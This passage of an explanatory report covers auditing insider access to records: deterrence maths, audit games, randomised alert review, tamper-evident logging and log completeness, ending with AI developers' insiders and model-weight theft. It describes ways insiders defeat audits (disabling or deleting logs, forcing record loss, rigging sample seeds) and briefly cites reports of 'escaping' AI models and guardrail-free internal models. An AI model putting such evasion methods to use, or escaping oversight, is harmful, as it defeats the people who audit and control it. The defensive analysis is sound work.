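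The condition is less reassuring for bulk theft, because the clerk can lose the job only once. If the clerk sells 100 files before the month's audit, the gain is $50,000, but the chance of being caught rises only to about 70%, so the expected penalty is about $35,000. In this example, selling files becomes profitable on average once the clerk sells at least 33. An organisation can fix this by making penalties rise with the amount of misuse, for example by prosecuting large thefts, or by auditing often enough to catch the clerk early.

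Many insiders don't make this calculation. The NSA employee who searched for a former girlfriend's e-mail addresses on his first day with access was probably not thinking about his salary or the sampling fraction. Careless staff may not realise that they are breaking a rule. A spy who plans to leave the country before the audit has made F close to zero, so no realistic sampling fraction will deter him. The organisation has to limit what he can take.

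People who weigh the risk respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, so an audit they haven't heard of won't deter them. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* analysed 303 survey responses from a large Taiwanese medical centre. How certain and how severe staff thought the sanctions were both predicted their intention to comply with the privacy policy. But people don't always do what they intend, and the survey did not measure whether the same staff opened files they shouldn't have.

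### Why selection has to be unpredictable

Suppose a hospital can check either all of its celebrity files or all of its ordinary files each week, but not both. An insider can sell a celebrity's file for $6,000 or an ordinary patient's for $2,000. If he is caught, he keeps the money but pays a $6,000 penalty. Assume for simplicity that reviewers recognise every misuse they read.

| Files checked that week | Insider sells a celebrity's file | Insider sells an ordinary file |
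|---|---|---|
| Celebrity files | $0 | $2,000 |
| Ordinary files | $6,000 | −$4,000 |

If the hospital always checks the celebrity files, the insider sells an ordinary one and makes $2,000. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because his chance of being caught is zero. Alternating between the two kinds of file on a known timetable is even worse, since he can wait for a week when the celebrity files go unchecked and make $6,000.

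If the hospital instead checks the celebrity files with probability q and the ordinary files otherwise, the insider expects to gain 6,000 − 6,000q dollars from a celebrity's file and 2,000 − 6,000(1 − q) dollars from an ordinary one. Both equal $1,000 when q is 5/6, so he has no reason to prefer either category, and his expected gain is half what it was under the best fixed rule. The hospital could do this by rolling a die every week and checking the ordinary files only on a six.

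He still gains, though, so he isn't deterred. A penalty of F deters him only if q is at least 6,000/F and 1 − q is at least 2,000/F. Both conditions can hold only if F is at least $8,000. At $10,000, neither kind of theft is profitable on average if q is between 60% and 80%. If reviewers recognised only half the misuse they read, the minimum penalty would double to $16,000.

The hospital can tell everyone about the die, as long as nobody can see the roll before deciding what to steal.

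### Audit games

Real organisations have more than two kinds of record, and they choose how harshly to punish. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models both. The organisation can inspect one of n possible violations, or "targets". It announces the probability of inspecting each target and a punishment level x between 0 and 1. The insider then attacks whichever target is best for him. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

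If the insider attacks a target that the organisation inspects with probability p, the payoffs are:

insider: p × (value if inspected − x) + (1 − p) × (value if not inspected)

organisation: p × (value if inspected) + (1 − p) × (value if not inspected) − ax

The values differ between the two players and from target to target. The last term, ax, is the cost of punishment, which the organisation bears whether or not it catches anyone. Without this term, the organisation would do best to audit almost nothing and deter people with very severe punishment. Blocki and colleagues argue that a harsh regime makes employees fearful, which lowers productivity. The "audit fatigue" that FBI witnesses described is this kind of cost, although the evidence for it was weak.

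To solve the game, the organisation assumes that the insider will attack the first target, then finds the probabilities and punishment that give the organisation the highest payoff while keeping that target the insider's best choice. It repeats this for every target and picks the best result. The calculation is hard because p and x are multiplied together. As x rises, the organisation's payoff can go up, down and up again, so a simple search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The paper's main result is an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best answer in a reasonable time.

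*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows for several reviewers who can each inspect only certain targets. A manager might check only her own staff, or a privacy team might not handle financial records. The paper also lets the punishment vary by target, and finds that in the best solution the punishment for the target the insider actually attacks is always zero. Punishing that violation would cost the organisation money and make the insider less likely to choose the target that everything else has been arranged to steer him towards.

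This would be an odd policy for a hospital to announce. It arises because the insider in the basic model always attacks something, so the organisation can only choose which violation it would rather suffer. The 2013 paper shows how to add a dummy target that represents doing nothing. An organisation needs that option in the model if it wants to deter misuse and not just redirect it.

Neither paper tested the method on real insiders. The experiments in the 2014 paper used randomly generated payoffs and measured computing time. With 200 targets and 100 reviewers, a mathematical shortcut reduced the time from 234 minutes to 81. SHARPS's *Audit*, a page about the project behind this research, acknowledged that the project's models of insiders with known incentives needed more work before anyone could use them in practice.

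The basic game also has just one insider, whose preferences the organisation knows. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models one auditor facing many agents with different preferences. It relates its idea of robustness to "pessimistic" equilibria, in which a player who is indifferent between two options picks the one that is worse for the auditor. Assuming the worse choice is a sensible precaution. In the die example, the insider was indifferent between the two files, but the hospital might have cared more about one of them.

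### Learning the allocation from experience

Most hospitals don't know what a snooper would gain from a given file. A related method doesn't need this information, because it learns from the results of past audits. *Audit Mechanisms for Privacy Protection in Healthcare Environments*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, illustrates the method with a hospital that has $3,000 to spend in each audit cycle. An inspection costs $100, so the hospital can make 30 per cycle.

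Staff make 100 accesses in the cycle, 30 more sensitive and 70 less sensitive. A violation involving a more sensitive access costs the hospital $500 if its own audit finds it and $1,000 if an outsider reveals it. A violation involving a less sensitive access costs half as much. The hospital considers four ways to divide its inspections and gives each a weight of 1, so each has a 25% chance of being used.

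Judging by the figures, the hospital first draws the split of 10 sensitive and 20 less sensitive inspections. Of two sensitive violations, the audit finds one and an outsider reveals the other, which costs $1,500. Of four less sensitive violations, the audit finds one and outsiders reveal two, which costs $1,250. The hospital then estimates what the other three splits would have cost and updates the weights.

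| Inspections (sensitive, less sensitive) | Observed or estimated loss | New weight | Chance of use next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30 | $2,750 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 10, 20 | $2,750 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 20, 10 | $2,250 | 2.0 | 44% |
| 30, 0 | $2,500 | 1.5 | 33% |

The split of 20 and 10 would have cost the least, so it becomes the most likely choice. The hospital may still choose the other splits, which lets it keep learning and stops insiders from predicting its choice.

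Blocki, Christin and colleagues, in *Regret Minimizing Audits*, prove a guarantee for this kind of method. "Regret" is the difference between the hospital's average loss and the loss it would have had under the best fixed split, chosen with hindsight. The proof does not assume that the insider is rational or follows any pattern. He can even know the method and adapt to it. With N possible splits and T audit cycles, the regret is at most about:

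2 × √(2 ln N / T)

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. If losses are scaled so that the worst possible cycle has a loss of 1, a hospital with four splits and weekly audits has a regret limit of about 0.46 after a year. Getting the limit down to 0.1 would take about 1,100 cycles, which is 21 years of weekly audits or three years of daily ones. The method may learn much faster in practice, because the limit has to hold for the worst insider imaginable.

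The hospital can also have low regret and still lose a lot, because an adaptable insider may do well against even the best fixed split. And the losses include only violations that somebody discovers. In the example, the fourth less sensitive violation was never discovered, so it added nothing to the hospital's losses, although it violated the patient's privacy just as much. Blocki and colleagues say that outside audits, lawsuits and damage to an organisation's reputation have to give it enough reason to look for violations.

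### Ordering alerts under a budget

Hospitals that already use alerts have to decide which ones to investigate first. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's record system logged about 1.8 million accesses on a working day and raised more than 30,000 alerts, according to *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018). If auditors always start with the most serious type of alert and work down until time runs out, an insider who knows the order can choose a patient whose file will trigger an alert near the bottom of the list, which the auditors may not reach.

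In the model, the hospital randomly draws the order in which it checks types of alerts, using probabilities it chooses in advance. It also caps the time it will spend on each type, so one common type can't use up all the available time. The insider knows the probabilities and caps but not the order drawn. He picks a patient, or decides not to snoop, by weighing the benefit against the effort of the attempt and the chance of a penalty. The hospital tries to make the insiders' best options as unrewarding as possible.

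Finding the best policy is very hard even for a computer, because the number of possible orders grows quickly. Yan and colleagues therefore used approximate methods. On an artificial problem small enough to solve exactly, these methods came within about 1% of the exact answer at suitable settings.

The researchers then used 28 working days of Vanderbilt's log from 2017, which contained 48.6 million accesses. They removed repeat visits by the same employee to the same patient's file on the same day, which made up almost 80% of the accesses. They defined seven types of alert from combinations of four facts: whether the employee and patient shared a surname, shared an address, worked in the same department, or lived within half a mile of each other. These produced about 420 alerts a day on average. For the game, the researchers sampled 50 employees and 50 patients and let each employee consider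 opening any of the 50 files.

They compared their policy with three simpler ones.

| Policy | Order of alert types | Caps on each type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-based | Random, with calculated probabilities | Calculated | Lowest loss; zero with 90 or more audits |
| Random caps | Calculated | Random | Usually the best of the three simpler policies, but clearly worse than the game-based one |
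| Random order | Purely random | Calculated | Much worse, except close to the game-based policy at 20 audits |
| Most serious first | Fixed | None | Very poor |

For a hospital that can't run the full model, the most useful finding is that "most serious first" did poorly. Insiders could predict the order, so they chose accesses that reviewers wouldn't reach. The same problem applies to any organisation that reads its alerts strictly by risk score.

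The claim that about 90 audits a day would deter everyone is much less reliable. Nobody observed any employee being deterred. The researchers assigned snooping a benefit of 10 to 27 points, with a penalty of 15 for being caught and a deduction of 1 for each attempt, and they acknowledge that these numbers were ad hoc. Under these numbers, even the least rewarding type of snooping remains worthwhile until the chance of an audit reaches 36%. Giving all 420 daily alerts that chance would take about 150 audits a day, so the result probably depends on which alerts the 50 sampled employees could trigger. The researchers also assumed that reviewers always recognise improper access when they examine it.

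### What if the insider can't see the alerts?

Another objection is that these models assume the insider knows too much. A nurse who looks up her neighbour probably doesn't know that the system measures the distance between their homes. She may not know that she has triggered an alert, and she can't see how many others the reviewers have to check.

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, address this by assuming an even better-informed attacker. He sees every waiting alert and every past investigation, and knows the probability of each future one, but not which alerts the reviewers will pick next. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who knows less can't do better, so a policy designed for this attacker works at least as well against the nurse.

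The argument is sound for that kind of game, but a hospital that prepares for an expert may catch fewer of the ordinary snoopers on its staff, because it spends time on obscure alerts that no real snooper would think of exploiting. Tong and colleagues tested their method on data from network intrusion and fraud, where opponents are more calculating than most hospital staff.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, instead tell the insider about the alert. When an access looks suspicious, the system can warn the user that the access may be investigated and ask whether they want to proceed. Vanderbilt introduced a similar message in 2018 for the files of celebrities and other prominent patients, and required users to give a reason.

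Showing the message every time isn't necessarily best. Suppose the insider can sell an ordinary file for $2,000 and faces a $6,000 penalty, and the hospital can audit 20% of suspicious accesses. Without warnings, his expected penalty is $1,200, so he always goes ahead. If every suspicious access triggers a warning, the chance of an audit is still 20%, so he ignores the warning.

Suppose the system warns on a random 60% of suspicious accesses, and reviewers draw all their audits from those. An access with a warning then has a one-in-three chance of an audit, which raises the expected penalty to $2,000 and leaves him nothing to gain, so he may as well stop. Warning on slightly fewer accesses would give him a definite reason to stop. He still goes ahead in the 40% of cases with no warning. The hospital catches nobody, but the share of his attempts that succeed undetected falls from 80% to 40%,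 with no extra audits.

The insider could defeat this scheme by retrying until no warning appears, so the system would have to give the same user the same answer for the same file. He would also learn from repeated warnings which accesses look suspicious. Some honest staff would back away from files they need, and the 2019 model subtracts this loss from the hospital's payoff. In tests on 10 million real accesses with more than 26,000 alerts, selective warnings gave the hospital a higher calculated payoff than policies without them, though the staff's choices came from the model, as in the earlier study.

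### Warning e-mails in a real hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports a trial of how staff at one medical centre responded to a warning. The centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees in early 2018, and 219 of them received an e-mail on the night of the access. The e-mail said that the system had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no warning. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, and it later confirmed that all the accesses were improper.

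| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

The researchers describe this as a 95% reduction in repeat offending, relative to the 40% of the unwarned group who offended again. If the groups were comparable, the e-mail stopped about 38 of every 100 people who received it, since about 60 would not have offended again anyway.

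Whether the two groups were comparable depends on how the hospital chose who got the e-mail, and the accounts conflict. The article describes the trial as nonrandomised but also describes the warned employees as "randomly selected". MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists it as randomised. The article does not explain the selection method, so it is safer to treat the trial as nonrandomised. Its methods section also includes an unrelated sentence about comparing the Medicaid costs of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which raises doubts about the editing.

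The trial also had a commercial interest behind it, since the registry lists its lead sponsor as Protenus, a company that sells patient-privacy monitoring. Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article*, a page promoting the result, confirms that one of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, was its chief executive and co-founder. This doesn't make the result wrong, and the gap between 2% and 40% is too large to be due to chance. But an independent replication with a documented method of randomisation would be much more useful than another sponsored trial.

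Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as before, so the e-mail mainly stopped people from going back to a file they had already opened. The other 13 are too few to show much about whether a warning makes staff more careful in general. A warned employee might also have asked a colleague to look, or found a way to look that the system didn't flag, and either would have counted as a success in the trial.

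Employees who got the warning also learned that the hospital had already noticed them. This is a much stronger message than a 1% chance of selection in next month's sample, so the trial doesn't measure how well random audits deter people who have never been caught. A hospital could test that directly by announcing heavier audits on some wards, chosen at random, then measuring misuse on every ward with the same random sampling method.

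## How can auditors know the log is complete and unaltered?

*Real-world Cases of Insider Threat* (Lewis, Tammariello and Voninski, 2017) describes a case from a Carnegie Mellon University database of real incidents. A systems administrator on contract to a government agency stole data from its classified and unclassified systems after about three years in the job. To hide the theft, the administrator disabled networking on some machines and switched off the application that would have collected their logs centrally. A sample of the central log, however large, could not have included records that never reached it.

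Someone can also delete records after the system has written them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an IT contractor dismissed in May 2021 got back into his company's network by impersonating another contractor, reset about 2,500 passwords and cleared several system logs. An altered log can also incriminate an innocent person. In another of Lewis and colleagues' cases, a network administrator who envied a colleague's position as supervisor planted destructive code and produced doctored logs to blame the colleague. The organisation fired the colleague before a deeper investigation found inconsistencies.

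Cryptography can expose a change to a log record or its deletion, but not an access that was never recorded. Preventing unrecorded access depends on how the organisation builds its systems and who controls them.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Changing even one letter of the data gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, the system computes each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

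Y_j = H(Y_(j−1), record j)

If someone edits record 500 in a log of 1,000, hash 500 and all the later ones change. An auditor who wrote down the last hash yesterday can recompute it today and see that it no longer matches.

A hash chain can't expose tampering by whoever controls the log unless someone outside has kept a hash. That person can edit record 500 and recompute the other 500 hashes in a fraction of a second, leaving no visible fault. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, suggest that machines enter their latest hashes in one another's logs. An intruder would then have to take over several machines to rewrite one log undetected.

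### Keys that the machine erases

A secret key can also protect the chain. The logging machine uses it to compute a tag for each hash, and nobody can compute a valid tag without the key. But an intruder who takes over the machine will find the key there, so the machine has to keep replacing it. After each record, it hashes the current key to get the next one, then erases the old one:

A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

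Hashing can't be reversed, so someone who takes over the machine after record 1,000 gets key 1,001 but can't work back to key 500 to forge a tag for record 500. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can use it to compute all the others and check each tag. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this kind of protection for logs. Schneier and Kelsey combined it with a hash chain.

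The method protects only records written before an attacker takes over the machine. It works better against outside hackers than insiders, because an administrator who ran the machine when logging began could have copied the first key and used it to forge every later record. The people under audit therefore shouldn't control the machine that holds the keys.

Ma and Tsudik point out two further weaknesses. An intruder can cut off the end of the log, where the evidence of the break-in is likely to be. The remaining records still have valid tags, so the logged machine appears to have been idle since the last of them, unless the trusted machine has a count of the records to expect. The intruder can also rewrite recent records and fool a reviewer who uses the trusted machine to check only the last tag. Checking every tag would expose the forgery, but the trusted machine needs the whole log first.

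Their remedy is to combine all the tags into one and erase the separate ones, so that an intruder has no older tag to go back to. A failed check then shows that something is wrong, but not which record. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reduces that problem by periodically saving an encrypted copy of the combined tag. The auditor can use these copies to narrow down where the tampering began, but the intruder can't read them.

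### Merkle trees

With a hash chain, proving that one record belongs to the log can mean going through much of it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The system hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, is left. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains that a change to any record changes the hashes above it, including the root.

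An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the tree. In a tree of eight records, the auditor hashes the record, hashes the result together with the hash of its neighbour, and then does the same with the hash of the next pair and the hash of the other four records. If the final hash equals the published root, the record is in the log. The operator supplies only three hashes, and every doubling of the log adds one more.

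| Records in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 100,000 | up to 17 | up to 544 bytes |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | up to 30 | up to 960 bytes |

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give an example in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. An auditor noted the root, k, when the log held four records, and the log now holds seven. If nobody has changed the first four, the new root is the hash of k and l, where l summarises the three new records. The operator sends l, and the auditor hashes k and l together and compares the result with the new root. For a log of 2^20 records, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

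Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested this approach on a log of 80 million events. Their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that a given event was in the log, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. It processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 if another machine handled the signatures. The hospital log at Michigan grew by about seven records a second on average, so a Merkle tree is fast enough for a hospital.

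Someone still has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will check a certain record or root can tamper with it undetected.

### Two versions of one log

A dishonest operator can keep two trees and show a different one to each auditor. Both trees grow properly and pass every consistency check, but one lacks the incriminating records. The auditors will notice only if they compare roots.

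This problem affects Certificate Transparency, the largest public system of this kind. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. If an authority issues a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that the bank can look for any it didn't request. These logs have exposed improper certificates from the authority Symantec. But Laurie and colleagues concede that a log's operator can show different versions of the log to different people, so users have to trust the operator.

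Outside witnesses can sign each root. Before signing, a witness asks for a consistency proof from the last root it signed, and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Suppose there are five witnesses and auditors accept a root only if four have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If auditors accepted three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both roots accepted. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies these methods to hardware benchmarks, also relies on a second signer and notes that the protection fails if the signers collude.

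A hospital could ask its regulator, its auditors and a few other hospitals to be witnesses. They would receive only hashes, so they wouldn't need permission to see patients' data. Other systems publish the root on a bulletin board that everyone trusts, or have users pass roots to one another. *Fortress* (2026) explores whether the contacts users already have, such as those in a messaging app, could replace a bulletin board.

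Witnesses don't help if the operator leaves a record out of every version. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, analysed this attack with software that checks security proofs. The log's operator signs a receipt promising to add a certificate, usually within 24 hours, but never adds it. Everyone who compares roots sees the same root, because the certificate is missing from every copy. Treitz found that comparing roots can't remove the need to trust the log, but checking receipts can. For users who opt in, Google's Chrome browser sends Google the receipts for a random selection of certificates, and Google checks that each certificate is in the log that issued its receipt.

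An organisation can audit its own access log in the same way. The log issues a signed receipt for each access to the system that holds the data, and an auditor picks receipts at random and demands an inclusion proof for each. The receipts have to be stored where the log's administrators can't delete them.

### Committing to the log before drawing the sample

These tools also make it possible to draw a sample that neither the organisation nor an insider can rig, provided the steps happen in the right order. The organisation first closes the month's log and publishes its root, its number of records and, for a risk-weighted sample, each record's chance of selection. If the list of chances would reveal too much, the organisation can publish a single hash of it instead. The random seed, the number that determines the sample, is drawn only after these are published.

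The seed has to come from a source that nobody involved can control. The auditor could throw a ten-sided die 20 times in front of witnesses, which gives 10^20 possible seeds. Software then uses the seed to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each record j:

u_j = H(seed, j) / 2^256

Record j enters the sample if u_j is below its chance of selection, π_j. If there are 100,000 records and each has a 1% chance, the sample will contain about 1,000, give or take 60 or so. Anyone with the seed and the list of chances can repeat the calculation to confirm the selection. The organisation hands over each selected record with an inclusion proof, so it can't substitute a cleaner one.

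If the seed were known before the root was published, an insider could work out which record numbers would escape review and time his misuse to fall on them. A log administrator could also edit the selected records before publishing the root. Letting the organisation choose the seed would be just as bad, because it could try different seeds until it found one that missed the records it wanted to hide.

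| Misuses in the log | Chance that a random 1% sample misses them all | Average number of seeds to try |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 23,000 |

A computer can try 23,000 seeds in seconds, so even an organisation with 1,000 misuses in its log could present a spotless sample.

Each record's chance of selection has to be fixed before anyone sees the seed. Otherwise someone could lower the risk score of an embarrassing record to keep it out of the sample. If the organisation can't produce a selected record, the auditors should investigate its absence as possible misuse. Replacing it with another record would give an insider a reason to get rid of the most incriminating records.

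An insider can still edit a record after the system writes it and before the organisation publishes the next root. Publishing a root every few minutes takes few resources and keeps that period short, even if the audit happens only once a month.

### No record, no access

None of this helps if the access never produced a record, as with the FBI's filter for surveillance data. The best protection is to make the record a condition of access. All requests go through one gateway, which writes the record, waits for confirmation that it is in the log, and only then fetches the file.

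A gateway can log every access only if there is no other way to reach the data. Backups, test copies, search indexes and disks may hold the same data, and administrators can often reach them directly. Encryption closes most of these routes. The organisation encrypts every copy and keeps the keys on a separate server, which releases a key only when it receives proof that the log contains a record of the request. An administrator who copies a disk can't read the data on it without a key.

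Certificate Transparency already works roughly like this. Laurie and colleagues say that browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would effectively force certificate authorities to log them all. Treitz found that the major browsers currently accept a certificate if it comes with signed receipts, usually two, and that none of them checks whether the certificate is in the log. They skip this check for efficiency and because asking a log about a certificate reveals which website the user is visiting. These reasons apply less to an organisation's own key server, which should ask for an inclusion proof where it can, because a receipt is only a promise to log something and the log's operator could still break it.

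This design has drawbacks. If the log breaks down, nobody can open anything, which could be dangerous in an emergency room. A hospital would need an emergency key, perhaps in a sealed device that counts each use. The log also shows only that someone received a key. If one key opens 10,000 files, a single record might cover 10,000 accesses, so each file or small group of files should have its own key that expires quickly. Once a user has a readable copy, the gateway can't record what happens to it.

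The organisation also has to put different people in charge of the system and its log. The agency contractor could reach the data and switch off the logging with the same privileges. With separate teams, a thief needs an accomplice or a second stolen account. Lewis and colleagues recommend an alert whenever anyone gains the power to delete log data. The alerts need protection as well, because in one of their cases an administrator removed staff from the mailing lists that received them. Lewis and colleagues also built a tool to show whether the analysts assigned to review the logs had opened them.

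Even a complete log can show the wrong person's name. The U.S. Secret Service (2023) described the indictment of a cloud engineer whom a San Francisco bank had fired. It alleged that he deleted the bank's code that night, ran a script to delete logs and opened sessions in other employees' names. Shared passwords caused a milder form of this problem at the Florida hospital. A key server that requires a physical security token for each session makes impersonation harder.

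### Counting accesses a second way

An organisation can estimate how complete a log is by comparing it with a count from a system that the log's administrators don't control. Suppose the log holds 100,000 access records for the month and the storage system counted 105,000 file reads. Scheduled backups explain 4,000 of the extra reads, which leaves 1,000 missing from the log. The log is then about 99% complete, with 100,000 of 101,000 reads recorded.

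If a log records 99% of 100,000 reads, the 1,000 missing reads may not be random. If they all belong to one insider who found a way around the gateway, auditors have no chance of catching him from the log, even if they review every entry. They should therefore track down the missing reads instead of treating 99% as a good score.

Auditors can check for missing records by matching each read to a record with the same file, account and time. Comparing the total numbers of reads and records isn't enough, because opening one file can cause several reads, and an insider could hide 50 unlogged accesses by adding 50 fake records of harmless ones. Matching avoids both problems, but it takes more computing and requires the clocks used to time the reads and the records to agree.

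Auditors can also compare the log with measured network traffic. If the log accounts for 10 terabytes of outgoing data in a month and the network equipment measured 12, someone should find out where the other two went. This comparison is good at detecting bulk copying but likely to miss small transfers. Even if the two measurements normally agree to within 0.1%, 10 gigabytes could leave unnoticed, enough for several million pages of text.

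Regular signals can show when a machine has stopped reporting. Lewis and colleagues describe machines that send performance data every 15 minutes, with an alert if the gap exceeds 15 minutes and 15 seconds. That alert might have exposed the contractor who disabled networking, but it wouldn't expose someone who suppressed only his own records while the machine kept sending performance data. A second alert reports when the program that forwards logs stops, but it ignores stoppages between 4 and 7 a.m. to allow for maintenance. An insider who knew this could stop the program during those hours without triggering the alert.

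The organisation can also test its own logging by having a tester open harmless files through every known route and check that each access produces a record. If all 300 accesses in a test are recorded, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than about 1% of accesses go unrecorded, provided the tests resemble normal use. But testers can only try the routes they know about, so someone should also watch ordinary users at work, as the Justice Department's lawyers did at the FBI.

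### How much do logging systems lose?

Logging systems can lose records without any tampering, because a busy computer may create records faster than the logging software can sign and store them. Zhao and colleagues measured this loss for system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. They compared their own system, Nitro, with QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, and eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection. They also built a version of eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added.

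| System | Tamper-evident | Records lost, mail-server simulation | Records lost, building the Linux kernel | Records lost, worst of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.9% | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with added cryptography | Yes | 35.7% | 9.8% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | No | 1.9% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% |

These were deliberately extreme workloads on a 36-core machine, and the losses came from overload, not an attack. But an insider could cause an overload on purpose. If he could run a program that made the computer lose 98% of its records, and the software dropped records at random, then opening a file during the overload would have only a 2% chance of being logged.

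QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the processor time the tests needed. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower in tests with everyday software, such as a web browser. Much of the gain came from letting each processor core sign its own records, so cores didn't wait for one another. The researchers tested their own design, but they published the code, so others can repeat the measurements.

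A variant called Nitro-R cut the overhead by another 34% on average by discarding repeats of the same event before signing them. That is sensible for reconstructing a hacker's attack, but it could weaken an audit that relies on counting. The police officers who searched for one license plate hundreds of times stood out because of the repetition. Nitro-R discards only repeats that occur within about a second of each other, so it would probably have kept those searches, but a version with a longer window might not.

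Nitro also assumes that the attacker starts without full control of the computer and gains it during the attack. It signs each record immediately, before the attacker can interfere. If an administrator already has full control, the organisation needs to send records straight to a machine he doesn't run. Schneier and Kelsey noted in the 1990s that a reliable, constant connection to a trusted machine would remove the need for their scheme. Most organisations now have such a connection, although, as the agency contractor showed, an administrator may be able to cut it.

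### When a cloud provider's staff open the files

Organisations that keep their data with a cloud provider also have to consider the provider's insiders. Google Cloud's Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their content and a reason for each access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or refuse an engineer's request to open their data to fix a support problem.

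These records let the customer check the reasons. If a record gives a support request as the reason, the customer knows whether anyone made one. Patients and drivers have the same advantage when they look at logs about themselves.

Completeness is harder for the customer to judge, because the provider writes the log and runs the systems it covers. A customer can get an independent count by keeping the decryption keys on its own servers, so that the provider has to request one before reading anything. The customer can then compare the key requests with the provider's log. The comparison is less useful if the provider keeps keys for a while, since one request could cover many accesses.

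### Keeping the log private

An access log is itself sensitive. A hospital's log can reveal that a politician has seen a cancer specialist, and a police log can reveal who is under investigation, even to someone who never opens the underlying files. Recording more reasons for access and other details to help reviewers makes the log more revealing.

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme encrypts every record with a separate key and computes the hash chain from the encrypted records. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the whole log is intact while receiving keys only for the records they are allowed to read. This suits sampling well, since someone who audits 1,000 records needs only 1,000 keys. But it makes searching harder, and reviewers often need to find every access by one user. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* addresses this problem. It argues against encryption with a shared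 key, because anyone who took over the logging server would also get the key. With public-key encryption, the server can encrypt records that only investigators can decrypt.

Publishing roots doesn't require publishing records, but hashes can leak information if the records are easy to guess. Someone who obtained the hash of one record could try every combination of doctor, patient and minute until one gave the same hash. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

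A single public log also suits certificates much better than it does private data. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of people's conversations with language models, does not publish complete conversations or put all users' records into one global log. Instead, a user's own devices compare roots with one another to spot conflicting versions, so far fewer people check each log.

Privacy is also a reason to delete old records, but deletion could hide misuse. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an operator remove records under an agreed rule, such as everything older than ten years, and prove that it removed nothing else. The organisation still has to choose how long to keep records. At the Bravis hospital, the patient asked to see the log four years after the secretary first opened her file. If the secretary had opened it at a steady rate and the hospital had kept records for only a year,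 about three-quarters of the evidence would have been deleted.

Reviewers are insiders too, and they could use the log to find out whose files are interesting. The organisation should record every search of the log in a second log, managed by different people, and include those records in the audit.

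## What do AI developers need to audit, and what do they do now?

Hospital reviewers mostly look for staff who read patient files out of curiosity or to sell what they find. An AI developer's staff could read users' conversations for the same reasons, but they could also copy a model or use one for something the public version would refuse to do.

### What insiders can reach

| Kind of access | Harm from misuse | What a useful record would show |
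|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model for good, outside the developer's control | Each read or copy, the amount of data and where it went |
| Training code and methods | A rival can skip years of research, or a saboteur can damage a model | Files opened, copied or changed |
| Models without safeguards | Help with cyberattacks or weapons | The prompts and answers as well as the login |
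| Safeguard settings | Weaker protection, possibly for every user | The setting before and after, and who approved the change |
| User conversations | Exposure, blackmail or persecution of users | Which conversations someone opened, and why |
| Internal search tools | A quick route to secrets scattered over many documents | The question and the documents behind the answer |

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a small random sample would probably miss the theft. But that copy is large. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, a hundred times the 10 gigabytes that a comparison of network traffic might overlook. Code and research notes are far smaller, and engineers open them throughout the day.

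An insider can misuse a model that lacks safeguards without taking anything out of the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of the public ones. A log that records only who used such a model would be nearly useless for detecting misuse, because using it is the researcher's job. The prompts may also be hard to judge, because someone testing whether the model will help with a cyberattack types much the same request as someone planning one.

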